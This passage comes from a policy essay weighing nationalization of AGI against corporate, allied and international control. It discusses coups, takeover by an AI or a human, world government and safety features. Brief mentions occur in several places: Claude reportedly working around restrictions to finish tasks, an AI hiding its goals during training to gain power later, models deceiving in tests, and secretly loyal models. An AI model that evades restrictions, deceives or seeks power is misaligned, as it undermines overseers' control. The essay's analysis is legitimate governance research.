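Supporters of nationalization answer that AI is already concentrating power in the hands of people nobody elected. The journalist Spencer Ackerman made the case in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Forever Wars in November 2025. AI executives say that their technology is vital to national security, and one has compared it to the atomic bomb. Ackerman argues that if they are right, the technology is too important to leave with a few billionaires, and only the state is powerful enough to take it from them.

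Ackerman returned to the subject in columns from the autumn of 2026, attacking a draft bill supported by Anthropic. By Ackerman's account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Ackerman also cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls control of the technology a "sovereignty question" and would pay the owners nothing.

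Opponents of nationalization share part of this concern. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who reject Senator Sanders's plan for public shares, think the most urgent risk from AI is the concentration of power, wealth and control among technology billionaires. The two sides disagree about whether giving that power to the state would spread it or concentrate it further.

A company's leaders could attempt a coup. They would be well placed to sell the army models that were secretly loyal to them, and voters could not remove them first. Their company might also get so far ahead of everyone else that the government could not control it. Hadshar and Davidson take this risk seriously, especially if a company's AI begins to improve itself. They suggest requiring the leading company to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with about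 a tenth of the computing power used for its best one.

They do not think one company has to end up with the whole market. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two projects can share the market and both make a profit. A third or fourth would need still more revenue, so rising costs could leave only a few companies, but even a few could watch each other.

At present a company that wanted to seize power would have to defeat the state, which has the army, the police and the courts. In June 2026 a single order from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market. A president who controlled a national project would already command the armed forces, and so would face fewer obstacles. Private control is safer in this respect, but this advantage would shrink as AI took over more of the government's work. If the army, the tax office and the police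 all ran on one company's models, the company's leaders might be able to disable the state from within.

Competition between companies is also a weak restraint on the government, because officials refused by one company can go to another. The Pentagon did this when it signed with OpenAI during its dispute with Anthropic. Still, that dispute became public and reached the courts, whereas an official running a state project could simply have replaced the manager who refused.

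David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, sees nationalization as the greater danger. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks warned in June of AI being used to rewrite history, conduct mass surveillance of Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. As a technology investor, Sacks has an interest in keeping the companies private, just as Ackerman has a political interest in weakening their owners. But both describe the same tools of control, and nationalizing the companies would not eliminate those tools.

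Ackerman's method increases the danger. Ackerman would use the president's powers under the Defense Production Act to force the companies to work for rates just short of confiscation. The act's power to seize property lapsed in 1953, and Ackerman wants Congress to restore it. The Supreme Court might object, as it did in 1952 when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Ackerman proposes to overcome that ruling by threatening to add judges to the court, or by adding them.

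Ackerman wants these powers for a democratic socialist movement, but each new president would inherit them. The plan would weaken one of the few institutions that can stop a president from taking over an industry, and then give the president control of AI, the most powerful industry.

### Could a democracy stop it?

A democracy has protections that none of the dictatorships in Svolik's figures had. The United States has regular elections, independent courts, a Congress that controls the budget, and 50 state governments with their own police. Officials and soldiers swear loyalty to the constitution, so a president who ordered a coup could expect many to refuse. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that between 1950 and 1990, no democracy collapsed in a country with a higher average income than Argentina had in 1975.

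This is good evidence that rich democracies are stable while people do the work, but weaker evidence about a country made rich by AI, because nobody knows exactly why income protected democracies. If the reason is that educated workers can organise, strike and leave, the protection might disappear when those workers lose their jobs.

In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at night and sent troops to the parliament building. Some lawmakers climbed fences to get inside, and all 190 who were present voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it said that parliament had been able to vote so quickly because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

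Machines that followed Yoon's orders exactly might have emptied the parliament building before lawmakers could vote to end martial law. Parliament would have kept its legal powers but had no way to use them. Truman returned the steel mills as soon as the Supreme Court ruled against him, though the court had no force to compel him. Legal limits on leaders have always relied on people who would refuse to obey a leader who ignored those limits. If AI does most of those people's work, the limits will hold only if the AI would also refuse to obey such a leader.

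Elections have a similar weakness. A president who misuses a national project can lose the next vote, and cannot be elected more than twice. But AI could advance a lot in four years, and whoever controlled the best systems could use them to find damaging information about opponents or flood voters with persuasive messages. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect some attempts to seize power to happen this way, with an elected leader removing one restraint after another rather than staging a military coup. Courts and journalists would have to recognise what was happening early, while the leader still needed enough people's cooperation for their refusal to matter.

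AI could also strengthen a democracy's defences against a takeover. If the AI systems in the army and the civil service were trained to obey the law over any person, a president could not frighten, bribe or dismiss them one by one, as earlier rulers did with officers and judges. Each agency could use models from different developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one model would not affect the whole government. If a single project developed all the models, both protections would be more fragile, because the same few people would train them and could change what every copy obeyed with one update.

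## How good would the long-run future be under different controllers?

A ruler who could never lose power might govern very differently from today's dictators, who fear coups and revolts. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that such a ruler might do little harm. On this account, China's leader, Xi Jinping, put Uyghurs in camps because he feared they would revolt. Nobody could revolt against someone who controlled a superintelligence, so that ruler would have no reason to run camps. There would also be so much wealth that the ruler could make everyone rich at almost no cost. Alexander thinks almost anyone who is not "actively a sadist" would be an acceptable ruler, including Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg.

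If Alexander is right, it hardly matters whether a democracy, a dictator or a company controls advanced AI, as long as people keep control of it. On the opposite view, a rich and contented world could still miss most of what the future might have offered, so a lot would depend on who made the decisions and whether anyone could argue with them.

### What a secure ruler might do

Another mansion adds little for someone who already has ten, but a second hospital may save as many lives as the first. People who care about others at all should therefore spend a growing share of their money on them as they get richer. A ruler who owned a galaxy might spend nearly all of it on strangers despite caring about them only slightly.

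The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think this argument has some force but doubt that it is enough (*Convergence and Compromise*, 2025, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* essay series). The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could give away $800 billion a year without getting poorer, but they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that. This is weak evidence, since some of them plan to give more later. Another reason for doubt is that some selfish desires have no limit. A ruler might want to collect galaxies or have thousands of blissful copies of himself.

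Superintelligent advisers could correct a ruler's factual mistakes and offer moral arguments that no human has thought of. But the ruler would still choose the advisers, and politicians today mostly pick people who share their outlook. They ask their advisers how to carry out a plan, but seldom whether their own values are wrong.

Even people who reflected sincerely might not end up agreeing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to two people who set off from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Almost everyone now agrees that health and wealth are good, partly because they help with nearly any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people have to decide what to use them for. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people refuse to act on them. If there are none, there is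 no obvious reason for different people to reach the same answer.

Past moral progress is also a poor guide to what a secure ruler would do. Slaves, workers and women helped win their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Farm animals cannot do this, and neither could digital minds (AI systems with feelings) if their designers made them unable to complain.

The weak point in this pessimism is that it assumes a good future requires a lot of moral agreement. Most people alive today would be delighted with a ruler who kept everyone healthy, free and happy, whatever the ruler's moral philosophy.

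### Why a very good future might be hard to reach

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, do almost anything they like, and have restored the natural world. They argue that even this world could fall far short of the best future that people could realistically achieve.

They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth half as much as the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best one and a 50% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than half as much as the best one. If they are right that few futures qualify, then many futures that look wonderful are worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. They admit that this is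 not intuitively obvious.

The argument is that one mistake can spoil an otherwise excellent world, and the people living in it may not notice, just as many past societies thought slavery was normal. A future society might own billions of digital minds as if they were software. If it gave them all a vote instead, they might soon outnumber humans and run everything. It could fill the world with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a triumph if only pleasure matters but a disaster if other things matter too. It could also let whoever reaches other stars first keep them permanently.

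MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the value of the future depends on five features, such as how society treats digital minds, and each gets a random score between 0 and 1. If the scores are multiplied together, one low score makes the result low. The first row below is their version, and the other two change its assumptions.

| How the five scores combine | Average value of the future |
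|---|---|
| Multiplied, with each score independent of the others | 0.03 |
| Multiplied, with all five scores the same | 0.17 |
| Averaged | 0.50 |

In their version, only about one future in a thousand scores above 0.48. But a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too, so its prospects are closer to the second row. Someone who thinks a happy world with one serious flaw is still mostly good would prefer the third row. The model is also too optimistic in that no score can fall below zero, though a future full of suffering could be worse than nothing.

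The fewest futures count as near-best on the view that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view a perfect civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. People who hold this view should also prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many readers will see that as a reason to reject the view. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most views that put a ceiling on value also count few futures as near-best. The main exception is a view with a fairly low ceiling, on which good things can make up for bad ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it implausible, but someone who accepts it has much less reason to worry about which decent government is in charge.

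### Why it might help if many people have a say

If only a narrow range of futures would be very good, few rulers would achieve one alone. But a minority with good values might still get most of what it wanted through trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and do not care about other galaxies, while a small group wants to fill those galaxies with happy lives. Both groups can have nearly everything they want. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues more generally that rivals with different values may do better by compromising than by fighting for complete control. Trade helps much less if the rivals want to use the same resources in incompatible ways.

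Trade also requires someone with good values to have something to trade. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the right moral view and would act on it. If rulers were chosen at random, a single ruler would have a 0.1% chance of being one of these people. A committee of ten would have a 1% chance of including at least one, and an assembly of a thousand would have a 63% chance. An electorate of 100 million would include about 100,000. Real rulers are not a random sample, and people who seize power may be less likely than others to hold good values.

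Giving many people power also has dangers. A majority may ban something that a minority values highly. A group could also threaten to create suffering unless others gave it what it wanted, and if it carried out even a few such threats, the harm might outweigh much of the good elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such threats could ruin a world of many independent powers, though they have not studied the problem closely. After weighing these arguments, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from an earlier estimate of less than 1%.

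Several powers could also keep each other in check and still produce a future none of them wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power, because voting and consumer choice count for less as AI takes over work and decisions. A government that tried to slow this down might fall behind its rivals, so competition could make the problem worse.

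The table compares five possible controllers under the two views.

| Who has lasting influence | If a good future is easy to reach | If it is a narrow target |
|---|---|---|
| A democratic state | Good, if it stays democratic | Many views count, but a majority could suppress the best ones |
| An authoritarian state | Good, unless its rulers are cruel or indifferent | Depends on the values of a few people |
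| A company | Much the same, with the chief executive or largest owners in charge | Depends on even fewer people, with no voters to answer to |
| Several powers in balance | Good, if they avoid war | The most room for debate and trade, but also for threats and drift |
| AI outside human control | Good only if it cares about people | Depends on values that nobody may have chosen |

### When one project decides for the world

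A balance of power may not survive the arrival of AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build it could become a world government in practice, even if nobody intended this:

1. The developers have to decide whose word is final when the AI's written principles are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own board.
2. If AI then improves itself very quickly, the project soon has superintelligence while everyone else has much weaker systems.
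3. The project could use it to automate nearly all of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from catching up.

The project could give power back by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but nobody could force it to. Outsiders would have a say only if progress was slow enough for them to respond, or if the project still depended on them for something, such as chips.

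Forethought thinks a company is least likely to reach this position, because its own government could take it over. No one has that power over a government project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until they received the model weights. A coalition of countries would be harder to pressure, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer rivals outside.

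Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition of democracies if the first project is likely to end up ruling the world. Companies' rules were not designed for political power, and a chief executive could outwit or ignore the board. In a coalition, the other members could resist one government that turned authoritarian. Forethought argues that including every country would add much less, because going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from there to all eight billion multiplies it by only 80.

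That arithmetic counts how many people have a say but not how much their views differ, and most of humanity would still live under a government they cannot vote for. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. A global democracy might therefore choose to become less democratic, though the 31% figure is also worrying.

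Forethought would make the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began this way. But a project that had become stronger than all its partners combined could break the agreement, just as Fearon's rising state can break its promise to be generous later. A deadline would be more credible if, when it arrived, several governments could still shut the project down. Forethought says it holds its conclusions weakly, and they concern only what would be desirable if a world government emerged.

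### Would a human dictator be better than an AI?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson compares an AI that seizes power with a person who uses AI to do so. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for being selfish when they can get away with it, but AI developers can monitor a model far more closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson finds today's models kinder, more patient and more honest than people.

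But neither an average AI nor an average person would seize power. In this made-up example, everyone has a score for how well they would use power, the scores follow a bell curve, and only those who score below 30 would seize it.

| Group | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) | Average among those who would take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 60 | 30 | 14 |
| People, if their values differ little | 50 | 10 | 26 |
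| People, if their values differ as much as AI systems' | 50 | 30 | 12 |

AI systems have better values than people on average, but a human dictator is still safer unless people's values differ a lot, in which case the AI is slightly better. Davidson thinks they do differ a lot, and that those who seize power may be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for an AI. An AI with fairly good values might also take over if its developers had taught it to be kind but failed to teach it to leave people in charge.

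Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, but has a large reservation, which is that future models will probably be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward success, and less on kindness. In October 2026, Anthropic reported incidents in which Claude worked around restrictions to finish a task. These incidents fit Davidson's worry better than they fit a fear that AI will be cruel.

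Critics replied to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* in the comments on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought Davidson was right if it is easy to give AI good values but not if it is hard, and expected the newer training methods to make it harder. Another critic argued that a capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because that would help it gain power later, so its kindness would be almost no evidence of what those goals were.

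Others argued that a human ruler is less likely than an AI to cause extinction. Hardly any capable person wants humanity to die out, and even a tyrant who wants to be feared needs people to fear him, whereas an AI with strange goals might kill everyone as a side effect. As long as people survive, a terrible regime might still fall or improve. A defender of Davidson's view replied that past tyrants spared people partly because they needed them, and that a tyrant with AI companions and workers might not.

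Matthew Barnett goes further than Davidson. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls it largely arbitrary, from an impartial point of view, to prefer human values to AI values, since many humans also have terrible values. He would be happy to give AI systems legal rights and some control of the future, much as each generation gives control to its children. But this is a case for sharing power with AI, and people would have no power to share if an AI took all of it.

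The comparison affects the case for government control because a national project might make an AI takeover less likely but a human takeover more likely. Suppose it lowered the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 7% and raised the chance of a human takeover from 2% to 6%. The project would then be worth it only if a human takeover were less than three-quarters as bad as an AI takeover. Davidson's view would count against the project, while someone who expected an AI takeover to cause extinction might support it.

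### Would a Chinese lead be worse than an American one?

Many supporters of a US national project assume that Chinese leadership in AI would be worse. A participant in the forum discussion *About the US vs. China argument* thought this might be true but had never seen a serious, unselfish analysis of it.

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Oscar Delaney (2025) thinks most people might live fairly well under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which could relax some of its controls if nobody could overthrow it. But authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their controls, even when secure. Delaney also thinks the best futures will need new moral ideas, which free societies are more likely to produce and take seriously. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but is far more liberal, which suggests the problem is the party's rule rather than Chinese values.

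Delaney is fairly confident that an American lead would be better but unsure by how much, and the evidence is weak. The claim that Western moral philosophy is stronger rests largely on a general impression. Commenters pointed out that Mohism, an ancient Chinese school, resembles utilitarianism, and that the outlook of China's leaders has changed enormously several times in the past century. Charitable giving is 0.03% of national income in China and 1.44% in the United States, but many Chinese people expect families and the government to do what charities do elsewhere.

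The West has also produced ideas that could do great harm. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied to Delaney that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is more common in the West than in China, by a wider margin than the moral views Delaney favours. But David Althaus then reported a survey in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently supported such punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable, but the result should worry people who expect either country's values to produce a good future automatically.

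Institutions may matter more than values. In another forum debate, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), defenders of an American lead pointed to elections, courts and a free press. They argued that Americans could change direction once or twice while AI was transforming the economy, and would be more likely to hear about accidents in time. This is a good argument for American companies under American law, but a weaker one for a secret national project run by the president, because such a project would have fewer of these protections. The argument fails if the United States stops being a democracy.

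A June 2026 post on LessWrong, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, gives the best evidence on the other side. China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, though apparently to help its own chipmakers, which is ordinary industrial policy. It also publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. A party obsessed with keeping power might act sooner against an AI that threatened it, but local officials in an authoritarian state may hide bad news from their superiors. The post's claim that American laboratories never slow down is out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training by September.

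The two sides also disagree about safety. Far more people work on controlling superintelligence in the West than in China, and more have warned about it publicly. Some of them fear that training models to repeat official falsehoods will make the models better at lying. The June post found no good evidence of this. In one comparison it cites, the Chinese model GLM-5 deceived in 14.5% of cases, while two open models from OpenAI, the only American ones tested, did so in 47% and 59%.

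It is also unclear who would share the wealth more fairly. The CCP is officially communist, but Xi has criticised "welfarism" and prefers spending on industry to handouts. American voters could demand a share, as Senator Sanders's bill shows, though they have tolerated great inequality for decades.

A participant in the 2025 debate observed that the choice may be whether China reaches AGI six to twelve months after the United States or only three to six. Governments rarely get to choose between a future controlled by the United States and one controlled by China. The longer lead could allow more safety work, if American leaders used the time for it. But another commenter, replying to Delaney, argued that even if the Chinese government is worse for welfare than most democracies, the tension from trying to stay ahead of it could do more harm than a Chinese lead.

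## Does the answer depend on how the project is designed and who takes part?

The options go beyond an American or a Chinese government project. Washington could run a project alone, run one with allies that it consults, share formal control with other countries, or leave the work to companies whose shares anyone in the world can buy. These arrangements would affect welfare differently, mainly because in some of them the person in charge could dismiss or ignore everyone who is supposed to check their power.

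| Arrangement | Who decides | Who gains | Security | Rivals' likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The president, with a board if Congress creates one | Mostly people in one country | Potentially the strictest | The most alarm |
| Allied project | The US government, after consulting allies | The countries and companies that take part | Strict, but with more people to vet | Less alarm, because a surprise attack would be harder to plan in secret |
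| International consortium | Governments, with votes based on investment | Members, with a share for other countries that obey its rules | Strict, with the model weights split between members | Depends on whether they see an offer or an ultimatum |
| Companies with widely held shares | Managers and shareholders, under government regulation | Shareholders, users and the countries that tax them | Weakest, unless the government demands more | Some reason to invest, but probably not to stop competing |

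### Building brakes into a national project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer in the United States, without taking a position on whether the country should have one. The proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse does not report how many experts took part or where they disagreed, so readers have to judge the proposals by their arguments and by precedents from other dangerous industries.

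The report refers to four priorities but lists only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, stay able to give up the rush to AGI if it looks unsafe, and plan from the start for what happens afterwards. The table shows seven safety features that serve these priorities, and its last column adds how a determined president might get round each one.

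| Safety feature | How it would work | How a president might undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report dangerous abilities at set times and whenever they find one, and can object anonymously through a representative | Appoint managers who ignore reports and punish critics |
| Power to pause | Any technician can have a training run stopped, but longer pauses need senior approval | Press senior officials to end pauses early |
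| Board | Civilian technical experts approve or forbid large training runs and risky uses | Nominate loyal members and dismiss the others |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks that the project follows its rules, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe | Replace the auditors |
| Crisis planning | A separate office tracks rivals' progress and prepares for threats of war, stolen weights or a coup inside the project | Demand estimates that justify going faster |
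| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | Cut its funding |
| Limits on automated research | The board limits how far AI systems may speed up AI research, and what authority they get | Relax the limits through a friendly board |

Not all of this requires a state project, and the White House accord already asks private companies for some of it.

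The pause rules make it much easier to stop a training run than to restart it. A technician who suspects an imminent danger needs only one designated colleague's agreement to halt the run. The technician might then have an hour to explain the decision to the audit and risk teams, and a credible warning would reach the board within several more hours. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. A saboteur could misuse the rule, but the pause would soon end without senior approval.

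Before training resumed, the staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe enough, and more than a simple majority of the board would have to accept it. The project would also need a safety case before starting to train a model, before letting its own researchers use it, and before giving it access to more systems. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for AI much more capable than today's, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to delay AGI.

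The board's power would come from an act of Congress, so a president could not lawfully abolish it without Congress, but removing its members might be easier. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose appointment rules Hastings-Woodhouse suggests as a model for the board.

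Six of the seven features depend almost entirely on officials a president could replace or overrule. The seventh, verification work, is a partial exception because the United States could do this work with other countries, which could keep using the results after a president lost interest.

A national project might at least be easier to stop than many companies. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a government that later wanted to slow or halt domestic AI development would have fewer developers to coordinate. The project could also switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. Suppose five companies each had an 80% chance of agreeing to stop, independently of the others. The chance that all five would agree is about 33%, compared with 80% for a single project that was as likely to agree as each company. But a government that can order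 companies to stop does not need them to agree, so licensing could provide much of the same benefit.

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, still consider a national project far too dangerous. They rate its risk of misuse as low but its risks of war, bad lock-in and loss of control as high. For lightly regulated companies, they rate the risks of misuse and loss of control as high and those of war and lock-in as medium. These ratings are their own judgements, and both think AI will probably cause a catastrophe unless governments change course. They also note that the people in charge might have to give up power to turn the project towards a halt, and that a president who had just gained control of the world's best AI might refuse.

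### Adding allies

Allies could be a stronger check than a board if they had something the project needed, because a president cannot dismiss another country's leader. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, other democracies and the leading AI companies share the cost of training the most powerful models. One precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allies that pay more get more of the technology. The programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

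Belfield ranks this partnership against corporate and national projects on seven criteria, with 1 as the best rank.

| Criterion | Corporate | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: outsiders cannot steal the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: nobody deploys a model before rigorous tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: no harmful race that encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
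| Peaceful: little risk of provoking a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by those who run it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible: it has a reasonable chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria. Its ranks add up to 10, against 16 for each of the others, but this sum gives feasibility the same weight as every other criterion, even though an arrangement that never comes about does no good. The ranks are also Belfield's own judgements, and they do not show how large the gaps are.

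Several of the advantages come from having to keep partners informed. Washington would have to tell them when a training run was due, how long it would take and how much computing power it would use. It could share some of this with China, along with edited test results, to support its promises of restraint. A president who wanted to launch a surprise attack using AI would also find it hard to win over allies and companies in secret.

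But the allies would probably have no vote. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions, because formal voting could lead to deadlock or leave the United States in the minority. Allies could object, or leave and take their resources with them. The threat to leave would be serious while the project still needed Taiwanese chips and the Dutch machines used to make them. However, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, so they might not dare to leave.

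The threat would also be much weaker once the project had the chips and the AI. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States cut them off from its nuclear secrets after the war. Allies bring security risks too. The spy Klaus Fuchs, for example, joined the Manhattan Project as a British citizen. Belfield would reduce this risk by keeping the computers in the United States and letting American agencies guard them, but that would make it easier for a president to carry on without the allies.

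### Sharing control as Intelsat did

Allies could do more than object if they had votes. The main precedent is Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. The United States had the technology to build the network alone, but wanted partners because it meant the network to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement.

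Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules for new members guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5%, so some European countries had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

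Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

The Intelsat record shows that a powerful country can share control of a valuable technology and later give up its majority as promised. It is weaker evidence about AGI. The US armed forces had their own satellites, so the United States gave up little military power by sharing Intelsat. The American lead was also widely expected to shrink. A country whose lead was growing every month would have much less reason to keep its promise.

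Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to a consortium that would develop AGI. The United States would hold 52% of the shares. Eight other founders would hold 15% between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the consortium's rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other governments, companies and individuals. The members would hire one or more companies to do the work and would ban similar projects at home.

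The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but deploying a model, publishing its weights or changing the principles it follows would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block such a decision.

The founders' separate vote matters all the more because the United States could reach two-thirds without any ally. Only countries can vote, so shares that companies buy would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the consortium counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 68%.

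To stop the United States from taking over, Forethought would put half the computers in other founding countries and give every founder's leaders access to switches that shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, if that proves technically possible. But someone has to decrypt the weights to use the model, and whoever controls the computers at that moment might copy the weights. American soldiers could also occupy the data centres on American soil and try to disable the switches.

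China could join the consortium, though not as a founder, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Countries that agreed not to train very large models without permission would get cheap access to AI, part of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The consortium would shut all other countries out of trade in AI. Chinese leaders might see this mainly as a demand to accept American dominance.

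Forethought tentatively prefers the consortium to the other feasible options, but worries that it could make decisions slowly and concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a powerful project would respect any limits. One response is to put switches and keys under foreign control, but nobody has tested this against a government determined to get around it.

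### Companies that anyone can own

Foreigners could also get a stake in AGI without a treaty. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that one or more companies develop it and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could block dangerous products. It would also promise not to seize the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them. Unlike the stakes Washington has been discussing for itself, these shares would be open to rivals such as China, perhaps up to 20% per country.

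The industry already works partly like this, so this arrangement would not need years of negotiation or large sums of public money. Influential people in many countries would own shares, so they would have a personal reason to oppose both a seizure by the US government and an attack from abroad.

Bostrom also thinks the model is fairer than nationalization. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so an American state project would give the other 95.8% no ownership and no say. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Ownership split equally among all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. World share ownership is also very unequal, but slightly less so, at roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

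The result depends on counting the whole world. Within the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares, so most Americans would get a much bigger stake from a state project that treated citizens equally. The figures are also a poor guide to influence. In one of Bostrom's examples, some shares carry 1,000 votes and others carry one. If the founders held 1% of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else's shares had one vote each, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

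A better argument for the model is that a reckless plan would need the company's consent as well as the government's, whereas in a national project it would need only the government's. But this protection is weaker when there are several companies, because the government can turn to another one if the first refuses, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI.

The protection for investors could also reduce safety. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving foreign governments electronic keys, so that enough of them together could shut down American data centres if the US government broke its promises. This would make it harder for a president to seize the company for personal power, but also harder for a responsible president to take over a company that had become dangerous. The data centres abroad might also be easier to steal from.

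Rival countries would probably keep their own projects even if they could invest in an American company. Shares would do little to reassure China if the US government banned the export of the best models, and Bostrom claims only that investment might make rivals' efforts less urgent or smaller. Investment could matter more if everyone believed that racing was extremely dangerous, because a country that stopped would still receive some of the profits.

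When Bostrom posted the proposal on an online forum, one critic objected that it would give founders and early investors a fortune for making the world more dangerous. The critic had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic for that reason. Bostrom argued for a presumption against confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules, and said governments could still tax the very largest gains more heavily. Such a tax would reduce the reward, but the next founder would still expect to get rich, so the incentive would remain.

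Another critic asked what would happen if a company, or its AI, tried to take over the world. Bostrom answered that the government would regulate the companies, perhaps through a close partnership. But the proposal leaves the details of regulation to others, and nobody can judge how safe it is without knowing them. A third objection was that strict rules would remove some of the proposal's attractions. If governments banned profitable but harmful work and paid for safer work instead, the proposal would cost taxpayers more and appeal less to the industry.

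### When a model turns out to be dangerous

Suppose testers discover that a new model can guide an amateur through making and releasing a biological weapon. The model is fully trained, but nobody outside the developer has used it.

If the developer is a company with shareholders around the world, its managers learn of the problem first. Competitors are close behind, so delaying the release would shrink the company's lead. The managers may also have to tell investors, which would alert rivals that such a model is possible. Once officials know, they can block the release, but they also have to find out whether other companies' models can do the same. If officials want the model for a government weapons programme, the company can refuse and go to court.

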